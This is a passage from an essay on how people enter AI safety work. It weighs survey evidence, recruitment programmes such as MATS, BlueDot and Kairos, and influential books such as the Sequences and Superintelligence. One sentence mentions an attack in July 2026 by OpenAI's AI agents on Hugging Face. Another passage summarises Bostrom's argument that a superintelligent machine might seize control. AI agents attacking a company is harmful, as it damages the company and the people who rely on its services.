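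Open Philanthropy suggested that readers should perhaps mostly ignore its own rank, since it ran the survey and knew who had given each answer. Respondents may have wanted to please it, but that is unlikely to explain its whole jump from the open questions to the list, because they were no more anonymous in the open questions and hardly anyone credited it there. The list may have reminded respondents that Open Philanthropy had funded the workshop they had just praised. Rose also suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it.

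Some respondents gave inconsistent answers. Rose looked closely at 50 of them and found that about 20% had named one organisation, text or meeting place among their top four influences in life, then chose another over it from the shorter list. Rose attributes this to their being "humans filling out very long web forms". The open rankings are also based on small numbers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences, ranked third by number of top-four listings. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ranked fourth and fifth. Fewer than 16 people named each of them, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

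The ranking also depends on whose answers count most. Advisers gave each respondent a weight for the estimated altruistic value of their career, and most of Open Philanthropy's published rankings use these weights. OpenAI scored much higher with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to credit their employer and the advisers tended to rate those employees' careers highly. Rose and Zabel collected the answers shortly before a group of employees left OpenAI and formed Anthropic. An adviser who later decided that work at OpenAI was harmful would have to revise the weights. Six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it, and all six received the same weight, so no one had to rank colleagues.

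A few influences scored well however Rose counted: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. University groups received 65% to 75% of the credit given to all groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40% to 55%. Harvard also featured prominently in Bergal's nine stories. The four groups may have received so much credit because they were unusually good, or because the advisers knew many people from those universities.

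Personal contact mattered as well as organisations. Among the top-four listings that fitted a category, about 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to specific people, 15% to texts and 10% to groups and forums. In 79 of the 217 cases (36%), someone the respondent knew helped introduce them to the ideas. No one person introduced more than two respondents, so at this stage the movement seems to have spread through many ordinary acquaintances rather than a few gifted recruiters.

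Rose also found that respondents had more complaints about organisations and texts from the rationalist community than about the others, even where the net effect was strongly positive. Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories" and notes that the sample excludes anyone the movement had wholly repelled. The level of dislike among everyone who came across those texts is probably higher, though it is not possible to tell from the survey by how much.

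### The second survey

The team ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal describes the respondents as people doing important work on global catastrophic risks or relatively likely to do so, including employees of AI laboratories, staff at organisations working on AI, and promising people early in their careers. One aim was to evaluate the team's own grants. When respondents named their top four influences without seeing a list, 60% included a programme or organisation that the team was funding.

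| Influence, 2023 | Respondents who put it in their top four (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
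| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Bergal takes the 60% as evidence that deliberate efforts make a big difference to careers, including those of people who go on to do important work. The figure does show that most of these people encountered such efforts and remembered them, even though they were free to list four personal influences, such as a partner, instead. But it doesn't show what the same people would have done without the programmes. A student with no group at her university, for example, might have found the 80,000 Hours website a year later.

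Two things would also push the figure up whatever the programmes achieved. First, Open Philanthropy funded a large part of the available programmes and events, so anyone who had been to an organised event about these risks had quite likely been to one it paid for. Second, programmes make people easier for a survey team to find. If the 2023 team found respondents in much the same way as Rose and Zabel had, they were more likely to ask somebody who had met the advisers' friends at a funded workshop than somebody who had read books at home and then taken a job in the field. Workshops would then look important in the results even if just as many people had come to the field through reading.

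Writers still account for more of the answers than any single row of the table suggests. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander (named by 9 people) received 101 mentions between them, more than the university groups did. Since one person could name several writers, those mentions came from at most 31% of respondents. Respondents had four slots, so they could name both a writer and the group where they argued about him, and the counts don't show which came first or had more influence.

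MATS has only six mentions, although Hobbhahn and Kidd both rank it among their main influences. It was still new in 2023, so its graduates had had little time to build careers. No entry in Bergal's table corresponds to seeing AI systems improve, which changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. Perhaps few respondents had that experience, or perhaps they had it but did not think of it as an influence on their careers.

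### How people find effective altruism

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey every year or two and asks respondents where they first heard of effective altruism. The survey is open to anyone in or near the movement, and many respondents do no work on AI. In 2024, 17.9% had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog. *EA Survey 2020* reported 16.3% for personal contacts and 12.8% for 80,000 Hours.

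LessWrong's share of answers in the EA Survey fell from 39.1% in 2014, when it was the most common answer, to single digits. This does not show that the site no longer leads people to worry about AI, because the question does not ask about that. Someone who discovers LessWrong today, becomes frightened of AI and applies for a safety fellowship may never think of herself as an effective altruist, so she would have little reason to fill in the survey. If newcomers increasingly take such direct routes, as Bergal believes, the survey will miss more of the people who prioritise AI, and LessWrong's share of answers could fall while its influence on the field grew.

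The importance of a route can also change quickly. Podcasts were the first contact for 15.2% of people who joined in 2020, but they have been less important for those who joined after 2022. Just over half of the 2024 respondents who had found the movement through a podcast named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, which suggests that one broadcaster's interest in a subject can affect a year's intake.

Rethink Priorities read 1,196 descriptions of how people first encountered the movement and judged how much each owed to deliberate outreach. In 31.2%, there was an active effort, such as an advertisement or a student group's event. In another 24%, people had come across something the movement had made, for instance by searching the web for ethical careers. The remaining 44.8% involved neither and included people who had heard about it from a friend. The first two categories are hard to separate, since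 a publicist may have promoted a book that somebody finds alone.

Later influences look different from sources of first contact. When respondents could choose as many factors as they liked, 59.2% said 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved, 45% chose personal contact and 34.2% chose GiveWell. Among the highly engaged, 60.9% chose personal contact, compared with 26.5% of the rest. Friends may well draw people further in, but people who go to conferences and run groups will also make more friends there, which would produce a gap like this even if friendship had no effect on commitment.

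### Taking out the people whom 80,000 Hours sent

People reach the EA Survey through links shared by organisations that have their own audiences. For 2020, Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* reports that 465 respondents (22.6%) came from 80,000 Hours. In 2024 the share was 18.5%. Because the survey asks where people heard of the movement, an organisation that invites its readers to take it will increase the number of answers naming that organisation, even without meaning to.

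Rethink Priorities recounted without those respondents to check how much this mattered. The share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours dropped from 15.8% to 11.5%, and 80,000 Hours moved from second place to third.

These figures also suggest that roughly 35% of the respondents sent by 80,000 Hours first heard of the movement there, about three times the 11.5% among other respondents. Since 80,000 Hours sent 18.5% of the sample, a 35% share among them would produce the overall figure of 15.8% (0.185 × 35 + 0.815 × 11.5 ≈ 15.8).

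The 11.5% may not be the true figure, because it leaves out everyone who follows 80,000 Hours. They belong to the movement too, and removing all of them is as artificial as including too many. The right figure is about 14% if they make up 10% of the movement and over 18% if they make up 30%, but nobody knows which share is closer. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that correcting such biases is difficult or impossible without a benchmark, such as a census, and there is no census of effective altruists.

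The same check makes a bigger difference for the blog Astral Codex Ten, which referred 14.6% of the 2024 respondents to the survey. Excluding those respondents lowers the share who first heard of the movement there from 8.4% to 4.6%, and the share who call the blog important for getting involved from 25.4% to 16.8%.

Survey results can depend even more on which question is asked than on who is asked. In a 2022 survey of its own users, 80,000 Hours found that 61% considered it the most influential effective altruist resource for their careers. The table shows this alongside the other results for 80,000 Hours.

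| Who answered | Question | Share naming 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 EA Survey | Where they first heard of effective altruism | 15.8% |
| The same, without those it sent | As above | 11.5% |
| 2024 EA Survey | Important for getting involved (any number of answers) | 59.2% |
| The same, without those it sent | As above | 53.2% |
| Open Philanthropy's 2023 respondents | Top four influences, with no list to choose from | 20% |
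| Its own users, 2022 | Most influential resource for their career | 61% |

A fundraiser for 80,000 Hours could truthfully quote the last line, and a rival could truthfully quote the second.

### From poverty to AI

The EA Survey also asks what the movement should do with its resources, which measures how people prioritise AI risk more directly than any question about first contact. In 2015 global poverty was clearly ahead. By 2024 AI risk had drawn level with global health and poverty at the top of the ratings, and about 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. For AI risk, 35% chose the highest category, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports roughly 1,850 respondents.

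Self-reported engagement with the movement predicted these ratings better than age, gender, ethnicity, student status or years of involvement. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher and global health lower than less engaged respondents did. When Rethink Priorities asked how the movement should divide its resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to causes concerned with the long-term future, including global catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to helping people alive today. Less engaged respondents gave them 29.7% and 45.8%.

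One explanation for the link between engagement and prioritising AI is that the movement persuades people who joined for other causes, such as malaria nets. Another is that people who already worry about AI find more to do in the movement and become engaged for that reason. People who dislike the emphasis on AI may also lose interest or leave, which would raise average concern about AI among those who remain. A survey that takes a new sample each time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* warns against reading too much into the link. Its statistical models for individual causes explained only 2% to 11% of the variation between people, so engagement accounted for little of it, despite being the strongest predictor.

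The 2019 survey was slightly more informative because it asked people whether they had changed causes. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Among those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI and other catastrophic risks. Of all respondents whose single top cause was the long-term future, 55% had previously preferred another cause.

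This is the best evidence in these surveys that people commonly come to AI through another cause. Many of these people were looking for the most effective way to do good and had settled on poverty before they turned to the far future. The figure of 42% does not show why they switched, and it could be too high, since the survey missed people who left the movement because they disliked its new priorities. It could also be too low if some people have forgotten that they ever switched. Open Philanthropy mentions hindsight as a possible problem with its own 2020 answers.

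### What employers have said since

80,000 Hours estimates in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Most people now in the field therefore joined after the years the 2020 survey covers best, and many joined after the 2023 survey too. Bergal still relied on the 2023 answers when she argued for this kind of work in 2026.

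Most of the newer surveys are of employers. For *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours and its co-founder Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about the people they wanted to hire. When asked how newcomers could prepare, the leaders most often mentioned BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they could not find, to improve its own training.

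Employers are well placed to judge whether a course produces useful colleagues, but they know much less about why those colleagues started to care.

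## Records of recruitment programmes

Organisations that recruit and train people for AI safety keep records of who applied, who got in and where they work now. Many applicants never enter the field, so these records cover some of the unsuccessful cases that Bergal's stories and the surveys leave out. But the organisations also use these records to raise money, and they choose which figures to publish.

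### From a reading group to a job

A friend might take a computer science student to her university's AI safety group, which asks for some reading and an evening a week. Such groups can be very informal. Asya Bergal reports that Gabriel Wu, one of her nine, started with seven to ten people who met in a Harvard dining hall to talk about existential risk. Many groups now have outside support from Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024. Its Pathfinder Fellowship funds and mentors student organisers, and Kairos (2026) says the number of organisers has grown from 15 a semester to over 100. In late 2025 Kairos reported nearly 100 groups and more than $1.4 million in grants to them. Students who come once and never return leave little trace, so most people may drop out at this stage.

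Someone who stays interested might take an introductory course with BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. The course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several, and more than 10,000 people have taken BlueDot's courses. In 2022 the organisers did not know who was doing the reading or who came to each session. BlueDot now tracks both and disbands classes with low attendance so that the people who remain have engaged classmates. This is sensible teaching, but attrition will raise any success rate that counts only the people who finish.

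The next step might be a workshop or a bootcamp. ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day camps for about 20 people, who normally pay for their own travel. It says its best applicants have often already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. Some people skip the university part. *Experience report* is by a project manager from India who lives in Germany, and who read the 80,000 Hours book, found an ML4Good camp on the 80,000 Hours job board, and applied partly to see whether the arguments held up among people who took them seriously.

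Dropping out is common enough that some organisers take a deposit, which participants lose if they don't finish. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a part-time programme that took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to anyone who attended 10 of the 14 sessions and finished a project. All 19 people who finished answered the final survey, but the survey left out anyone who lost the deposit.

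Our student might then want to try research under a mentor. SPAR, a part-time, remote programme run by Kairos, offers this over three months. It had 309 participants in autumn 2025. Its latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects it to have well over 500 places. ARENA, a very technical bootcamp, takes about 30 people at a time.

In summer 2026, MATS offered a twelve-week programme in Berkeley or London, with housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed a first screening by a language model. Another round of automated scoring cut them to 804, who applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126, fewer than 6% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

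In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that applications for its career advice calls rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024. It held 284 calls in 2020 and 1,317 in 2024, so the number of calls per 100 applications fell from 31 to 14.

An interest in AI now helps people get an advising session with 80,000 Hours. In early 2025 the organisation announced that it would concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The head of its advising team writes in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that it still talks to people who want to work on its other top problems, but applies a higher bar to those not primarily interested in AI. If the people it advises today rank AI higher than those it advised in 2022, this change of policy could explain the difference even if no adviser changed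 anyone's mind.

### Where participants end up

The programmes' figures for later jobs are hard to compare because each programme counts differently. MATS published a survey of its alumni in 2024 and gives a newer figure in a call for applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* draws on answers from employers.

| Programme | Reported result | How it counted |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months | It does not define "impactful" |
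| MATS, 2024 | 78% doing alignment research, 29% of them independently | 72 replies, from 46% of alumni |
| MATS, 2026 | About 80% working in AI safety or security | Stated in a call for applicants |
| Kairos, 2026 | Around 80 people in full-time jobs at core safety organisations | An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked the results |
| 80,000 Hours job board, late 2025 | About 181 new placements | Survey of 91 organisations |
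| 80,000 Hours headhunting, 2023 to mid-2025 | 24 placements on which its search had some effect | 491 searches |

(The 29% in the MATS row is a share of everyone who replied; the other 49% worked or interned on alignment or control.)

80,000 Hours says that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. But 80,000 Hours' own estimates of the size of the whole field in 2025 range from over a thousand people to a few thousand. BlueDot may have taught a large part of the field, or the figures may be based on different definitions of an AI safety role.

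The headhunting figure, about one placement for every 20 searches, is the least impressive in the table but may be the most informative. For 15 placements in 2025, 80,000 Hours says that the person had not applied by another route and the employer was not otherwise considering them. Few programmes check what employers would have done without their help.

### Why funders pay for recruitment

The main reason is what Bergal calls the multiplier effect argument. Someone could spend a little time doing AI safety work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of their career. If the friend agrees, the recruiter has almost doubled her lifetime contribution.

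The argument's premises are that the recruiter would not have achieved more by doing the work herself and that people as able as she is are reasonably easy to persuade. Most of Bergal's evidence concerns the second premise, and it has convinced her employer, Coefficient Giving. Her team of 11 makes up a third of the funder's grantmaking capacity on AI and gave away over $150 million in 2025. The funder has since promised Kairos $50 million over two years.

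Bergal relies mostly on judgement to assess the value of the recruiter's own work. She worked half-time on grants for technical research in 2021 and left because she thought the recruitment team was several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical research offers better opportunities now. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood, told her that Redwood and MATS represent two philosophies of how to get more safety research done. He finds it very unclear which has worked better, but considers MATS at least competitive.

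80,000 Hours supposes that BlueDot's courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field. That would equal 100 extra careers, or about 14 for each of BlueDot's seven staff at the time. The 10% is only an assumption, but even 1% would mean 10 extra careers. That is still more than the seven staff could have supplied by taking research jobs themselves, though not by much once we count the money and the volunteers' time. The argument can therefore hold even if the courses are much less persuasive than 80,000 Hours supposes.

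A shortage of jobs is a more serious problem for the multiplier argument, because a BlueDot graduate who takes a post that an equally good stranger would have taken adds nobody to the field. 80,000 Hours replies that the best candidate for a post is often much better than the next. That is plausible for senior posts, but Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, a large number for a field of a few thousand people. They expect only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work, and Kairos now thinks the worst shortage is of generalists, such as people who can run projects. The multiplier argument is therefore stronger for recruiting someone to run a fellowship than for adding another junior researcher.

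### Whether workshops change minds about careers

Kairos, which took over a series of short workshops in early 2026, offers support for Bergal's guess that meeting people in person makes a career change feel possible. It says the workshops seem to be the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to move into it full time. It planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November.

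Neither Bergal nor Kairos has much evidence that events change what people go on to do. Events come up often in Bergal's nine stories and in her team's 2023 survey, but that shows only that people remember and value them. Kairos does not report what share of its workshop participants later changed jobs, or how that share compares with similar people who did not attend.

People who give up several days for a workshop on AI safety careers have probably begun to think about leaving their jobs, and many would leave soon afterwards even if the workshop had no effect. Almost any workshop in the summer of 2026 would also have been followed by many career changes. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. It thinks this is mainly because people feel more urgency. Many applicants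 told Kairos that their interest was triggered by recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the attack in July 2026 by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Organisers could test the claim fairly easily. Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* describes a three-day programme for experienced professionals that drew over 700 applications and turned away some top candidates for lack of room. We would learn more from asking those candidates and the participants a year later where they work than from another nine stories. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to think workshops help people who already accept the argument but doubt the field has a place for them. There is little reason to think workshops convince sceptics.

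### Estimating what a programme changed

The easiest way to estimate a programme's effect is to ask its alumni. Nearly four in five respondents to the 2024 MATS survey said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers makes the result hard to use, because people can answer "possibly" even if they think the programme is unlikely to have made the difference.

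In a later survey of 123 MATS alumni about how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor (MATS, 2026). MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply and treats the survey as an upper bound. A stronger CV or a reference also helps one candidate to beat another, so an alumnus could honestly say that MATS got him his job even if somebody just as good would otherwise have had it.

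A better method is to compare people a programme only just accepted with people it only just rejected. If the two groups were about equally promising, a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. Data from MATS suggest that the groups are fairly similar and that luck plays a large part in selection near the cut-off. According to MATS (2026), the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did in the programme.

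For its summer 2026 round, MATS could compare the 126 people who received offers with the 63 on its waiting list. Suppose that 80% of the first group and 65% of the second worked in AI safety 18 months later (both figures are invented). The gap of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction, so a single round could barely distinguish a very useful programme from a useless one. Several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison also says little about the strongest applicants, who may account for most of a programme's value but might have succeeded without it. And some of those on the waiting list will get in later, since about 26% of that round's applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

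Despite these problems, such a comparison would be much better than alumni's guesses, and fairly easy to make, because people's jobs are mostly public. None of the large programmes seems to have published one. Outside assessments are rare too. AI Safety Camp, a smaller research programme, commissioned one from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin, discloses that Arb's directors are alumni of the camp.

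Programmes can also calculate how much they spend per person whose career they change. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on advertising and YouTube sponsorship over two and a half years, then concluded that this was not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It planned to cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to about $1 million. This finding deserves more trust than most because an organisation gains little by announcing that its advertising fell short of its goals.

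### The cost of one career change

The organisers of a 2022 course on AI alignment, a forerunner of BlueDot's present courses, published enough detail to calculate a cost per career change. They offered places to 342 people at £440 each, or about £150,000 in total. They judged from the application forms that 18 of these people were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they surveyed the alumni, searched for each of them online, and found that 123 were working on it more or less full time. They divided by all 342 rather than only those who finished, so dropouts cannot have inflated the result.

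That is an increase of 105 people, or 31% of the class. Dividing £150,000 by 105 gives about £1,430 for each career change, which would be very cheap.

However, 85 of the 105 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and had tentative plans for getting into the field. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and the organisers believe that most of them would not be in the field without the course. If we count only these 20, the course changed the careers of 6% of its students, at a cost of about £7,500 per changed career. The simple before-and-after comparison makes the effect about five times as large because it also counts the 85 who already wanted to work in the field.

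The true figure could be higher or lower than £7,500. Many people who hope to enter a field never do, so the course may have been decisive for some of the 85. But ChatGPT came out during those two years and the number of safety jobs grew quickly, which might have drawn in some of the 20 without the course. Even £7,500 would be a good price for a useful career. MATS offers each fellow more than twice that in stipend and computing alone.

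MATS selects for prior interest even more directly. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), applicants rank different risks from AI and are scored on how closely their answers match a reference order. They also list the AI safety courses they have taken and say how long they have been involved. Because of this selection, alumni's concern about AI risk is no evidence that MATS persuaded them.

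### Convinced but still in the old job

The convinced programmer might have good practical reasons for staying at her bank. If she got into MATS, $15,000 would cover a summer, but she would then have to find work in a field with few jobs. BlueDot Impact has awarded $12.6 million in grants, partly to help people in her position change careers. One commenter under Bergal's post suggests a kind of insurance for people whom the funder encourages to start recruitment projects. If their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job, they would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expects this would rarely cost much, since most of them could find work quickly.

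80,000 Hours says that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, yet employers struggle to fill them because few applicants have the skills they need. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied when it advertised for someone to help run the programme. A bank programmer with management experience might be more useful helping to run the fellowship than as a fellow, but she may never consider it if she thinks working on AI safety means doing research.

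Research places also depend on mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so more money for stipends would not create many more places unless additional experienced researchers agreed to supervise. 80,000 Hours reports a similar shortage of managers and says experienced staff sometimes have to manage people even when they are better at something else.

Rejection can also persuade people that they are not suited to the work. MATS rejects more than 94% of its applicants, and its own data show that applications predict later performance poorly, so a rejection is weak evidence about an applicant's ability. Applicants who are rejected without an explanation are unlikely to know this. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers templates for rejection letters that suggest other ways for applicants to improve their skills.

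Older surveys suggest that people also lacked information. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes one from early 2021 in which people in industry mostly wanted jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics were more interested in reading lists and project ideas. One of the people who worked on the survey later recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents had asked for help that already existed. Most of today's programmes did not exist then, so newcomers now have many more to learn about.

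### When recruitment does harm

A recruiter can push people into work they are poorly suited to or put off people who might have helped. Bergal also worries about misrepresenting important ideas to large audiences and giving influence to people who then do damage. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud.

80,000 Hours thinks such outcomes are much rarer than good ones. It argues that most people think more carefully about their careers, notice when advice doesn't suit them and seldom give up on AI safety after one bad impression. Nobody has good evidence for the last claim because, as 80,000 Hours admits, people who never get involved are hard to survey. Bergal also thinks the good substantially outweighs the bad, but says this is a personal judgement. Both suggest that someone who thinks much of the field is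 harmful could still support the parts they consider useful.

The most serious objection is that recruiters may be supplying staff to the companies that make AI dangerous. BlueDot tells prospective students that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community, and MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its alumni's employers. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) to MATS's 2024 survey worked on making AI more capable, but alumni with such jobs may have been less willing to answer. Safety research at an AI company can also help it sell its products. The standard example is training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots better behaved and far more useful. People in the field still disagree about whether it was good for safety.

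Another reply is that the companies would have filled these posts anyway, perhaps with people who cared less about the risks. This may well be true of junior jobs with hundreds of applicants. But a recruiter who makes this argument should not also count each of those jobs as one more person working on AI safety.

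## Books and online writing

Many people who joined a student group or took a course on AI risk had already read about the subject. The texts they mention go back about twenty years, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's first blog essays. Most of the authors argue for much the same conclusion, but they start from different premises, and only some say when they expect their predictions to come true.

### Reasoning first, AI later

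Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote several hundred short essays, now known as the Sequences, which became the core reading of LessWrong. Many deal with ordinary mistakes unrelated to AI, such as looking only for evidence that agrees with you or accepting an impressive word as an explanation, and they teach readers to treat beliefs as probabilities. Yudkowsky then turns to evolution, which produces intricate designs without anything like a human mind, and argues that a machine could likewise be very capable without wanting anything a person would want. By that point a patient reader has accepted most of the argument's premises one at a time, on topics where little was at stake.

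In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), which explains a round of grants for work on the far future, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggests why the order might matter. He writes that many early arguments for AI risk were "weird" to people who expect experiments, because they are hard to test, and that they needed an audience used to judging a case by its logic and by what is known in related fields. He was explaining a grant for workshops on reasoning, but he compares their effect with that of the Sequences.

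Someone who learned from Yudkowsky how to judge arguments is not a fully independent judge of his argument about AI. If his approach gives too much credit to long chains of plausible steps, his readers will make the same mistake and find one another's agreement reassuring. Most of what he teaches comes from probability theory and psychology, so the essays are still useful, but it would help to have people who never read them check the conclusion too.

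Habryka counts the Sequences among the main reasons that a community concerned with existential risk exists. LessWrong users disagree about what would have happened without them. Some think the early effective altruists would have found the same ideas and accepted them a little later. Others think the movement took up AI largely by historical accident, because LessWrong was one of the three communities it grew out of. Bostrom had already included AI in his 2002 list of risks, but it's less clear that many young people looking for ways to do good would have read him.

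### Harry Potter for olympiad contestants

Yudkowsky published the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) online, chapter by chapter, from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry investigates magic by experiment. The Long-Term Future Fund estimates that it has hundreds of thousands of readers, most of whom read it for fun. The novel hardly touches on AI, but it led some of its readers to LessWrong, which had plenty of writing about it.

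In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin applied to the fund for $28,000, about $43 per recipient, to give the novel to 650 contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The fund's managers recommended the grant, but a private donor paid instead while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve payments, was still deciding.

Habryka argued for it because the novel shows readers a character who forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. Real findings about biases and genetics affect the plot, and an attentive reader can work out much of the ending in advance. The characters also care a great deal about humanity's future. Habryka says that a substantial number of the community's "top people" came in through the novel, including some of that round's grantees and grantmakers. He thought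 olympiad contestants were a good audience because they are very able and have not yet made many of their big decisions.

He called the team the weakest link because he did not know Yagudin. He was reassured because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with the people who had printed the novel in Russian, but the organiser of that printing later said there had been no coordination.

The grant annoyed some donors. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that there was no evidence that this was among the best uses of $28,000, and another commenter thought that something more directly about AI would be cheaper than 2,000 printed pages. Others pointed out that fan fiction puts some people off. Habryka replied that he wanted to help the contestants think better, not recruit them, and that he thought it would be wrong to try to persuade schoolchildren to join a movement. The competitions'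 organisers had read the novel and were glad to hand it out, but they would not have been glad to hand out a tract. He also said that grantmakers should not limit themselves to evidence that is easy to explain to others.

Habryka's reply about recruitment is decent, but it weakens his own evidence. The people he cites are impressive because they ended up working on the far future, which is the outcome he says he isn't aiming for. They are also the successes from an audience of hundreds of thousands, chosen by a committee that included some of them. Whether the novel improves anyone's reasoning is a separate question, which he answers mostly from his own sense of how such training works.

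A much larger giveaway, unconnected to the grant, has taken place in Russia. A crowdfunding campaign paid for about 21,000 copies in three hardback volumes, and most of those distributed so far went to the backers. Since December 2022 the organiser has also sent copies to winners of national and international science olympiads, about 1,500 of them by 2025, and over 2,000 copies have gone to libraries that asked for them. According to *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?*, more than half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. Such high ratings are less surprising given that the winners had requested the books and some had already read them.

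The organiser believes that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety entered the field through the novel. Two medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad responded to the project online. One said HPMOR was part of the reason he had gone into AI safety, and the other saw no value in sending it to possible researchers. For a long time the only follow-up was an email to some of the recipients about a fellowship for school pupils, which a couple of them won.

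### Bostrom's book and Urban's drawings

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is more demanding. He describes how a machine might come to exceed human intelligence, how quickly that could happen, and why the first such machine might be able to take control. Most of what follows depends on two claims, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal and that power helps with almost any objective. The second claim is also a step in Carlsmith's argument. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine told to make paperclips that turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclips. Much of the book is about remedies, and he finds problems with nearly all of them.

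Superintelligence (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a difficult book, but it reached The New York Times's list of best-selling science books. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in the summer of 2014, warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom exaggerated both what extra intelligence would let a machine do and how hard it would be to give it acceptable ethics. Davis suggested telling the machine to do nothing that a group of widely admired people, now dead, would have seriously objected to. Bostrom's supporters would answer that a machine could understand that instruction perfectly and still not care about it. Whether it would care depends on what training produces, which is disputed.

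Tim Urban brought a similar argument to people who were unlikely to read Bostrom. In January 2015 he published a two-part series on his blog Wait But Why, with stick figures, jokes and a long discussion of how fast technology has changed. Urban presents himself as someone who knew little about AI and became alarmed as he read. Readers can follow him without feeling lectured, but they also rely on his choice of experts.

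### A test of four essays

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how Scott Alexander tested whether essays like these change minds. In 2016 he assigned about 3,000 readers of his blog one of five texts, according to the last digit of their date of birth. The texts were Urban's, a draft of Alexander's own question-and-answer guide, two by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen, and a placebo essay on whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs. Seventy per cent said they finished their text.

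Average concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays did significantly better than the placebo but not significantly better than one another. Cantor pointed out that his was about a fifth as long as the rest and did only slightly worse. Readers also scored the likelihood of particular steps in the argument, again from 1 to 10:

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
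| Human-level AI arrives before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
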